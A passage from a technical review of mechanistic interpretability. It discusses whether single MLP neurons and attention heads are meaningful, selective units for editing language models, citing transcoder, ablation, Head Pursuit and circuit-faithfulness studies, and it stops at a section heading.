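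Some of the features were compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many individual neurons distinguished such a pair almost perfectly from text that contained only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The model could still identify "social security" by combining several neurons. Three neurons in one layer all responded to the phrase but otherwise had little in common, and the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else.

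Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at any given token, so two pairs are never active together and they avoid the problem that features 1 and 3 caused in the pentagon. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, which they would need to filter out interference by subtraction.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to just one kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. Silencing one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model increased the average prediction error on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore respond to just one kind of text and still have too little effect on the model's predictions to be useful for editing.

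They also warned against judging a neuron by the examples that activate it most. One neuron in an early layer responded to many unrelated phrases, but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Another neuron responded to both section titles and the titles of scientific papers, with paper titles accounting for less than half of its activations. A classifier based on it still scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting paper titles, because section titles were too rare among the examples that weren't paper titles to lower the score much.

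### Two features in one gated neuron

Pythia's MLPs apply a non-linear function to one number per neuron. In gated MLPs such as SwiGLU, the activation is instead a product:

a = σ(g)u, where g = w₁ · r and u = w₂ · r

Here w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's two weight vectors, and r is the normalised residual stream. The function σ(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. A strong activation therefore usually requires a large positive g, and then a is roughly gu. The activation then has the same sign as u, so the input resembles w₁ + w₂ when the activation is strongly positive and w₁ − w₂ when it is strongly negative.

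In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that strong positive and negative activations were about equally common, and that the two input directions were roughly perpendicular. They therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign. The two features have opposite effects on the residual stream, because the MLP multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by a positive number for one and a negative number for the other.

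A neuron that appears to have two unrelated meanings may contain two fairly clean detectors, one in its positive activations and one in its negative activations. Zeroing the neuron removes both. Someone who wants to remove only one can zero just the activations with that sign.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

A transcoder learns its own features for an MLP layer, and these can point in any direction. If neurons were poor units, there would be little reason for these features to line up with single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such matches in 13 publicly available transcoders for open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with one to 27 billion parameters. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its input and output directions both had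 a similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron.

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. The table gives their share of all active features in six of the models, averaged over each half of the layers, with a threshold of 0.7. The figures for Gemma 3 4B are from the sparser of two transcoders.

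| Model | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half from the middle of the model onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski emphasise this pattern, but not every model shows it. The average share was higher in the later half of the model for 11 of the 13 transcoders, and exceeded 50% there for seven. It ranged from 10% to 46% in the earlier half and from 14% to 59% in the later half.

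Neuron features also tend to reappear when a transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. When each had a million features, only 22,000 had a match, of which 10,500 were neuron features.

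This result depends on how the transcoder is trained. The figures above come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active for each token. With JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred across seeds, and only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what the other stable features represent, so their data do not show that neurons are the only stable units.

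They also compared how the outputs of each transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features. The neuron features therefore account for nearly all of the transcoder's limited similarity to the MLP.

These findings support the first premise, that neurons are meaningful units, more than the second. The output of an MLP is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a transcoder can reduce its error by copying a neuron whether or not that neuron has a single meaning. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron 5039 in layer 22 responds to both "red" and "transparent", and so does a transcoder feature that matches it. A different transcoder had features for "red" alone, and their output directions were close to mixtures of a few neurons, including neuron 5039 and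 one that responds to colour words in general.

### Strong and weak activations

To test how easy neurons are to interpret, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed an AI judge ten pieces of text that activated one neuron and ten that activated another. The judge then decided which of the two neurons a further piece of text activated. They ran the same test with transcoder features. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the examples came from the very top of each unit's activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the examples came from across the range.

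The ten examples were the strongest in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they covered only a narrow band at the top of the range. An edit confined to activations that strong would almost never take effect. In a second test with a wider selection, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the 4,096 strongest activations in a million tokens for each of 50 random neurons. They sorted each neuron's activations into 16 clusters according to which other neurons were active. A judge shown examples from two clusters of the same neuron assigned a new example to the right cluster 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the strongest 0.4% of a neuron's activations can therefore contain several recognisable themes. The strongest activations of neuron 5039, for example, included "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", though some of the themes found in the test may be close variants of one concept.

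Neurons did worst on narrow features. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished the pair from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that activated each selected unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. Probes on the neurons still classified the pairs accurately, much as Gurnee and colleagues had found with compound words, so a neuron can help to identify a word pair even if other text activates it more strongly.

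The 75.6% is partly due to how that transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the equivalent figure was 21.7% for one transcoder, 2.6% for another with a simpler training objective, and 0.6% for neurons.

Neurons matched a larger share of the word pairs in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. Another expert is always active. Each layer has about 92,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons in the routed experts matched 20.1% of the word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that a model with many more neurons can give more of them a narrow meaning, although the two models also differ in other ways.

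Neurons had no such disadvantage on broader properties. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks, covering sentiment, toxicity, programming languages and other subjects, and each classifier used only one neuron or one transcoder feature. Neurons had a higher average score in all eight models they compared, by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single neurons are therefore more promising targets for a broad property than for a particular phrase. However, these scores measure how well a neuron predicts a property, not what else activates it.

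### When two meanings are one word

A neuron that seems to represent two unrelated concepts is sometimes just responding to one word with two meanings. For example, a neuron that is active for "bank" in both financial news and a description of a river may represent both concepts or only the word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, distinguished between these possibilities using 407 ambiguous words. They measured the similarity of neuron activations in pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, and in pairs that used different words with the same meaning. Activations were more similar in the pairs that shared a word in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared a word and 0.076 for pairs that shared a meaning.

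They then classified neurons by how much their activations differed between the two senses of a word. A neuron was sense-selective if the difference was more than twice the typical variation within a sense, and fewer than 1% were. Sense-blind neurons were active for the word, but their activations differed between senses by less than half of that variation. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The table gives the results, averaged over 53 words.

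| Change in perplexity | Neurons selective for A | Neurons selective for B | Sense-blind neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Sentences with sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Difference between the two | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, an average of about 2.8 for sense A and 10.5 for sense B. The result for sense A is weak, because ablating random neurons changed its perplexity by more, though in the opposite direction. The result for sense B is much larger than any effect of ablating random neurons. In a separate measurement, sense-selective neurons affected the model's predictions three to five times as much as the other groups did in small models, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with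 12 to 13 billion parameters.

Word ambiguity explains only part of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for this ambiguity in GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word.

The distinction matters to someone editing a model even when it doesn't change the count by much. A neuron that represents the word "bank" carries one property, as the second premise requires. But silencing it to change what the model writes about finance will also affect what the model writes about rivers, because the neuron represents the word and not just its financial sense.

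### Editing part of a neuron's range

If a neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret than its weak ones, always setting the neuron to zero may do unnecessary damage. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000, where the target feature is present, and 0.5 or −0.5 on the other 999, where it helps to represent other things. Measured as the sum of squared changes in activation, the disturbance from zeroing the neuron is 100 on the first token and about 250 on the others combined, so 71% of it falls where the target feature is absent. Zeroing only activations above 5 has the same effect on the target feature and leaves the neuron's activations on the other tokens unchanged.

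Some evidence suggests that strong activations account for much of a model's predictive ability. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen activations per token in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero, which badly damaged the model's predictions. After they trained a linear correction to each layer's output, however, the predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs. The need for a correction suggests that the weak activations also matter in combination, which is another reason not to remove them unnecessarily.

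An edit that applies only when a neuron's activation is above a threshold can miss the target feature where that feature activates the neuron weakly. It can also affect any other feature that activates the neuron strongly. Such an edit to neuron 5039 would change "transparent" along with "red".

Haider and colleagues tested a more general version, which edits an activation only when it falls within the range typical of the target concept. If μ is the average activation on examples of the concept and σ is now the standard deviation, the range is

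μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

The edit set activations inside this range to zero and left the others unchanged. It was meant to stop the model from recognising one class in a text-classification task, such as sports news, without affecting its recognition of the other classes. The table compares this edit with zeroing the same coordinates whatever their value, and shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

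| Model and task | Target: full edit | Target: range edit | Other classes: full edit | Other classes: range edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopaedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The range edit removed the target almost as well as the full edit and did less damage elsewhere. When the target was a news topic in Llama, the range edit raised perplexity on ordinary text from 7.0 to 8.0, while the full edit raised it to 12.8. But both edits still did severe damage to the other classes in Llama, so neither was selective in that model.

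Overlap between the ranges probably explains part of the remaining damage. Suppose the activations for two concepts both follow bell curves with the same spread. If their averages are two standard deviations apart, a range edit aimed at one concept also changes 69% of the activations for the other. At three standard deviations it changes 31%, and at four it changes 7%. A narrower range would change fewer of these, but it would also miss more of the target concept's activations.

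These results do not transfer directly to single MLP neurons. Haider and colleagues edited 30% to 50% of the coordinates of the model's hidden state at once, near the final layer, where the architecture gives no reason to treat single coordinates as meaningful units. For each concept, the values of each coordinate roughly followed a bell curve. In the gated MLP neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, most activations were close to zero and a few were very large, so using a threshold to edit only the large ones could leave most tokens unchanged. The edit could still affect other features that produce large activations in the same neuron.

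## What one attention head does

An attention head can add vectors to the residual stream in many directions, whereas an MLP neuron always adds along one fixed direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, each head can write anywhere in a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. That subspace can hold 128 features in perpendicular directions, or more if the directions overlap slightly. Because a head can carry many properties without superposition, the second premise, that a component carries only one property, is harder to meet for a head than for a neuron.

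Scaling a head's output changes every feature it adds by the same factor. Suppose that on some token a head adds 3 units of a feature for French and 4 units of a feature for formal style, in perpendicular directions. Halving the head's output reduces these to 1.5 and 2 units.

| Edit | French | Formal style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Halve the head | 1.5 | 2 |
| Silence the head | 0 | 0 |
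| Invert the head (multiply by −1) | −3 | −4 |
| Subtract the French direction | 0 | 4 |

Inverting the head's output changes the residual stream twice as much as silencing it, because the head then subtracts both features instead of adding them. Only the last edit can change French without also changing formal style. It requires a learned direction, since the individual coordinates inside a head are arbitrary. Inference-time intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, adds such directions to selected heads.

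The harm from the coarser edits depends on what else the head adds along with the target. If this head never added formal style when processing French text, silencing it there would remove only French.

### Where a head looks, what it copies and what it promotes

A head's attention weights determine which tokens it reads from. Its value vectors determine what it copies from them, since each vector contains only part of the information in the residual stream at one token. Its output matrix determines the direction in which it writes to the stream, and so which next words it makes more likely. A head can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

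In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each head directly raised the model's score for the correct answer, and split that amount by the words it came from. In subject heads, the subject's name contributed more than ten times as much as the words that state the relation, such as "is in the country of". In relation heads the ratio was reversed, and mixed heads drew on both.

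Subject heads copy facts about the subject regardless of the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, and barely depend on the subject, although preliminary results suggested that they depend on it more in larger models. The model ranks the correct answer highest because both kinds of head promote it, as do mixed heads and MLPs.

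Knowing which tokens a head attends to is not enough to predict what editing it will do. One subject head promoted basketball but no other sport, while another copied a country's currency and cities along with its name. One relation head helped with questions about both sports and countries.

Attention patterns are also weak evidence that a head matters. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which very different patterns produced identical predictions. In some settings, the patterns barely distinguish one head from another. *Less Is More* (2025) looked at a layer of Qwen3-8B about 20,000 tokens into the model's answer to a mathematics problem, and compared the 4,000 tokens that each of 32 heads attended to most. These sets overlapped heavily across all the heads. The heads could still differ in how they weighted those tokens and what they copied from them.

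An edit can change which positions a head attends to without changing the value vectors. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept vector at one of ten positions in a prompt, and the model had to report which. They then forced a few selected heads to attend to a different position. In all three models tested, that position became the most frequent answer. Such an edit helps when a head attends to the wrong position, but not when it attends to the right one and copies too much.

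### The case for specialised heads

The induction head is the standard example of a specialised attention head. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, then at the next "Harry" an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found this attention pattern in 100 of 1,088 heads across several models. Kadem and Zheng describe earlier work that found heads linking verbs to their objects and pronouns to the nouns they refer to.

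More recent studies have found other kinds of specialized heads. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked heads in a multilingual model and identified English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and miscellaneous ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) identified three roles that heads play in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But searching for the heads that serve one task may not reveal what else those heads do.

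### Head Pursuit

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that people can edit a model through its specialised heads. Its five-step method relies on the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction in this matrix, so a head that writes along the direction for "red" directly raises that token's score.

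1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record what each head adds to the stream, averaged over the tokens of each prompt.
2. List words that belong to the target concept, such as the names of colours, and collect their directions from the unembedding matrix.
3. For each head, find the direction that best matches its outputs across all the prompts, and subtract the part it explains. Then find the direction that best matches the remainder, refit all the directions chosen so far, and repeat, typically for 50 rounds.
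4. Rank the heads by the share of their variance that the chosen directions explain.
5. Multiply the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by −1 to suppress the concept, or by a number such as 5 to promote it.

Applying the same decomposition to the whole vocabulary instead of a word list shows which tokens a head promotes. The top five tokens for one head in Mistral-7B were December, July, April, October and February. For another they were COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton.

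To reduce toxic text from Mistral-7B, Basile and colleagues extracted toxic words from the model's own responses and inverted the heads that best matched them. As a control, they inverted ten random sets of other heads, with the same number in each layer. The table gives toxic responses as a percentage of the unedited model's, using the median for the random sets.

| Heads inverted | Web prompts: chosen heads | Web prompts: random heads | Engineered prompts: chosen heads | Engineered prompts: random heads |
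|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83% | 102% | 83% | 97% |
| 16 | 67% | 100% | 68% | 95% |
| 32 | 66% | 113% | 49% | 95% |

The effect extended to toxic words that Basile and colleagues had not used to select the heads. Inverting 32 heads reduced the frequency of these words to 72% of its original level on the web prompts and 56% on the engineered ones. Inverting eight heads did not reduce it on the web prompts.

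Inverting randomly chosen heads does not reduce toxicity, so the improvement depends on which heads are inverted. However, the toxicity tests did not measure text quality, so some of the improvement could come from responses that are also less coherent.

The captioning experiments do measure quality. Basile and colleagues edited 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, and used CIDEr, a standard score, to compare its captions with human ones. The figures below are percentages of the unedited model's.

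| Concept | Concept words after inverting chosen heads | After inverting random heads | Caption quality after inverting chosen heads | Concept words after multiplying chosen heads by 5 | Caption quality after multiplying by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18% | 115% | 91% | 139% | 92% |
| Sentiments | 10% | 132% | 98% | 497% | 90% |
| Quantity | 10% | 103% | 83% | 150% | 93% |

These are large effects for a small loss of quality, and part of that loss is unavoidable, because removing colours from a caption makes it less similar to a human caption that mentions them. Suppressing a concept can also make a caption wrong. After the quantity edit, a caption about two men holding a large check became one about a man holding a check.

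The evidence for selectivity is weaker. Step 4 ranks a head by the share of its output that the concept explains, but step 5 inverts the whole output. If colour words explained 36% of the variance in the top-ranked head's output, the edit would also invert the other 64%. Basile and colleagues did not report whether the colour edit changed words for sentiment or quantity, which would have shown whether inverting the rest of the output affected other concepts.

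Basile and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on trivia questions after inverting attention heads chosen for country names. Inverting eight or more of these heads noticeably reduced the model's score on questions whose answer was a country. Its score on the other questions fell more gradually, and inverting random heads had no significant effect. The researchers expected some drop on the other questions, since many of them also involve countries.

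The control results were less clear in two other models that classify images. Inverting 32 random heads reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 41% of its original level in Gemma3-12B and 38% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Inverting the chosen heads reduced it to zero in both models, so the choice of heads still mattered, but inverting that many heads clearly does damage even when they are random. Inverting eight random heads left accuracy at about 95%.

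### Counting the roles of a head

A method that starts from colour words will not discover that a colour head also completes web addresses. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues instead started from the heads and examined all 144 in GPT-2 small, which was already an old model at the time.

They trained an SAE on each attention layer, using the outputs of its 12 heads placed side by side. Each SAE feature therefore has 12 segments, one per head. The length of a segment, divided by the sum of all 12 lengths, indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. For each head, one annotator inspected the ten features with the largest shares from that head and judged whether they were related.

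| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 (9.7%) |
| All related except one or two | 8 (5.5%) |
| Two clear groups | 4 (2.7%) |
| Polysemantic | 118 (81.9%) |

Kissane and colleagues summarise this as about 90% of heads having at least two roles, which counts every head outside the first row. That standard is strict for a noisy method, since they could interpret only about 80% of random features in a separate check. If every head had a single role but each of its ten features had an independent 20% chance of being uninterpretable, only 11% of heads would pass on all ten. Another 57% would have one or two exceptions, but only 5.5% actually did. Noise could therefore explain why so few heads passed on all ten, but not why so many fell into the last row.

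The count also depends on what the annotator regards as one role. All ten features of one head promoted words that suited the current topic, but the topics were unrelated, so the annotator called the head polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could equally be a general context head. Induction heads, by contrast, have one role but many features. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues identified 586 features that came mainly from one induction head, and 450 of them behaved like induction, each for a particular word. Silencing that head would disrupt the copying of hundreds of words, even though "induction" sounds like a single behaviour.

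Ait Hou and Hwa found that attention outputs, like MLP activations, are more similar when two sentences share a word than when they share a meaning. So a head's features may look unrelated in meaning but respond to the same word.

For one head, number 2 in layer 10, Kissane and colleagues checked the result without an SAE. The head's features suggested that it performs two unrelated tasks. One is copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in captions numbered "2/8" and "5/8", and the other is completing the random characters at the end of a web address. They wrote test prompts for each task and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 2 did the most damage on both tasks. This is stronger evidence than the annotator's judgement, but it covers only one head.

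*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) defines polysemantic heads by ablation. The researchers ablate a head in an image generator and measure how much this changes the model's ability to distinguish features such as colour and shape. They call the head polysemantic if the change passes a threshold for more than one feature. This definition is more relevant to editing because it measures what an edit would do, but how many heads qualify depends on the threshold and the features tested.

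### Attention superposition

An attention operation moves one kind of information from one kind of token to another, such as copying "you" after a word that came before "you" earlier in the text. A head can perform several operations or share one with other heads. Researchers call this attention superposition when it lets a layer perform more operations than it has heads.

When heads share an operation, silencing one can leave part of the operation in place and also introduce a side effect. Suppose on some token head 1 adds u + w to the residual stream and head 2 adds u − w, where u is useful and w is a by-product of another operation. Together they add 2u, and w cancels. Silencing head 2 leaves u + w, so half of the useful signal remains and w no longer cancels.

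He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to separate these operations by training a replacement for an attention layer, called Lorsa, to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. Lorsa has thousands of small heads, each of which writes along a single direction, as a neuron does. For a layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the original 12, and 64 of them are active on each token. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, and 128 are active.

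For each small head in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues then counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of its output.

| Original heads needed | Share of small heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | About half |
| 2 | About a quarter |
| 3 | About an eighth |
| More than 3 | About an eighth |

By this breakdown, about half of the operations are spread over several heads. The main text of the same paper gives a figure of about 25%, which matches the share that needs three or more heads, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 90% threshold is also high, so an operation that is 85% in one head counts as shared, even though silencing that head would remove most of it. Other operations are divided more evenly. For example, two induction heads contribute almost equally to the small head that copies "you".

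In Llama-3.1-8B, each small head handles a narrower part of a familiar task than a label such as "arithmetic head" suggests. For the sum 36 + 62, three of them copy information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

Kissane et al. counted the features in each head, which bears on whether editing a head will have side effects. He et al. counted the heads behind each operation, which bears on whether silencing one head will remove that operation. Both results depend on learned dictionaries, and as *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) points out, the success of these dictionaries does not directly test whether superposition exists. A method designed to find thousands of narrow units will tend to describe a layer in those terms.

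Evidence from newer models supports the idea of shared heads but does not include a comparable percentage. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) examined heads that help with translation in two EuroLLM models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Some heads attended between the same kinds of word in several language pairs, and someone editing the model could reasonably call this one role. Five others served different grammatical phenomena, different language pairs and different relations between words.

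Methods developed for older models may also need changes before they can provide such a percentage. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures overlap between heads directly from their weights, but only in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The shared weights in grouped-query attention produce many tied scores.

### Selective on a narrow set of inputs

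As with neurons, a head's other roles may not matter for the task the edited model is used for. A model used to write recipes may never need to complete a web address, so the digit-copying head could still be a good target.

Some evidence suggests that heads can be this specific to a type of input. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compared a selected set of heads with 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. On prompts with two names, replacing the selected heads' outputs changed the model's preference between answers by 1.092, while replacing those of the other sets changed it by between −0.023 and 0.056. On prompts with three names, the change was only 0.240 for the selected set and reached 0.250 for at least one of the others, so the selected heads no longer stood out.

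However, an ablation can have a large effect on the target behaviour without being selective. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an experiment on five heads selected for a copying task. Ablating these heads one at a time increased the prediction error on new copying examples by an average of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for random heads. None of 1,000 random draws matched the selected heads. But the increase was only 0.139 nats larger than on an arithmetic task, where the error rose about two-thirds as much. For random heads, the middle 90% of such differences ran from −0.130 to 0.163, so the selected heads were not clearly more specific to copying than random ones.

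Arithmetic might be irrelevant to an editor who only cares about copying. A fair test of the narrow claim would therefore measure other behaviours on the inputs where the editor plans to use the edit. For the recipe model, a tester could silence a head that promotes French words and check whether quantities, cooking times and the order of the steps stay the same. Silencing random heads from the same layers would show how much change to expect from any edit of that size.

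A more informative test would compare silencing the whole head with removing only the target direction from its output, on the same narrow set of inputs. If the head carries nothing else on those inputs, the two edits should have almost the same effect on the model's predictions. If the learned direction captures the whole target, any difference would come from other information in the head's output, including information the editor had not thought to test for.

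Both tests need many inputs because the head's other roles may be rare. If an edit causes no side effects on 300 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. On a system that handles a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 faulty responses a day.

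## How few neurons a behaviour needs, and whether others can replace them

Editing a neuron that carries only one property may still have little effect on a behaviour. The behaviour may also depend on thousands of other neurons, or other neurons may take over once the editor silences that one. The third premise of component editing is that the behaviour depends on only a few components and that no others will replace them.

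If a model needs both neuron A and neuron B to answer a question correctly, an editor can change the answer by silencing either one. But if either neuron is enough on its own, silencing just one changes nothing, so the editor has to find and silence both.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for the model's behaviour on some task. Its nodes are single units, such as neurons, and its edges are the influences of one unit on another. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes, because a neuron may matter only at the subject of a sentence.

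Researchers score a circuit by ablating everything outside it, and then by ablating the circuit itself. Let m measure the behaviour, for instance as the model's score for the correct next word minus its score for a wrong one. Ablating here means setting a node to its average over a dataset. Averaged over many examples, the two scores are

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with every node ablated) ÷ (m in the intact model − m with every node ablated)

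completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with every node ablated) ÷ (m in the intact model − m with every node ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, despite the confusing name, because a value of 0 means that the nodes outside the circuit cannot produce the behaviour without it.

Suppose a model has two groups of neurons, A and B, and someone proposes A as the circuit. Let m be 4 in the intact model and 0 with every neuron ablated.

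| How the groups produce the behaviour | m with only A working | m with only A ablated | Faithfulness of A | Completeness of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does everything | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each contributes half | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Faithfulness is 1 both when group A does everything and when group B can replace it, so it doesn't show whether silencing A will work. Completeness does, because measuring it involves silencing the circuit, as an editor would. When both groups are necessary, A is a very unfaithful circuit but still a good target for suppressing the behaviour.

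Completeness only covers the nodes the researchers considered. If those nodes are the model's MLP neurons, a completeness of 0 means that silencing the circuit does as much harm as silencing every MLP neuron. Attention heads could still contribute to the behaviour.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of the four sentence patterns in their benchmark, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, kept the highest-ranked ones, and scored the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

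Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the neurons, unlike the output coordinates, form a privileged basis. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector is usually nonzero in all 4,096 coordinates. Preserving one neuron's contribution therefore means preserving thousands of output coordinates, along with whatever every other neuron adds to them.

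The rest of the improvement came from a better way of ranking neurons. Like attribution patching, both the old method and the new one estimate a neuron's effect as

(activation − activation on the paired sentence) × slope

where the slope is the rate at which m changes with the activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations. It took ten backward passes through the model in this study, and it can be noisy in deep models. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues adopted, takes one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. In the copy, normalisation divides by a fixed number, attention patterns stay constant, and the non-linear function in the MLP becomes multiplication by a constant.

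The last change lets RelP measure effects that the true slope can miss. SwiGLU uses a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of −1.28, the number is 0.22, so the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is zero, so a method that relied on the slope would assign the input no effect, although setting it to zero would change the output by 0.28. RelP holds the 0.22 constant and multiplies it by −1.28, which recovers the whole −0.28.

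SwiGLU also multiplies two numbers together, which causes double counting. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the slope for each is the other number, so the estimated effects are 3 × 4 and 4 × 3. They add up to 24, twice the actual product. RelP halves the slopes to correct this. The simplified copy serves only to rank the neurons, and all reported scores come from the original model.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons (about 0.04%) had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same scores, which fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many active transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The neurons kept their advantage over MLP outputs when Arora and colleagues ranked them without the paired sentences, as an editor would have to do for a behaviour with no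 obvious opposite.

The low completeness is encouraging for editing. Silencing these 200 neurons harms agreement about as much as silencing all the MLP neurons, so the remaining neurons evidently do not compensate. But editing a single neuron may have little effect, since each would account for only half a percent of the total if all 200 contributed equally. The test also used the same four patterns throughout and did not measure what else the neurons do.

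A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, or 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 80%. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, address this during training by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then prune whatever a given task does not need. The remaining neurons often correspond to recognisable concepts, and an editor can follow the few connections from each one to see what a change would affect.

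This reduces capability somewhat and does not help someone who has to edit an existing model. The agreement circuits are more relevant for that purpose because they come from an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues speculate that gated MLPs and mixtures of experts are making ordinary models sparser too, but they did not compare architectures to test this.

### The Texas circuit

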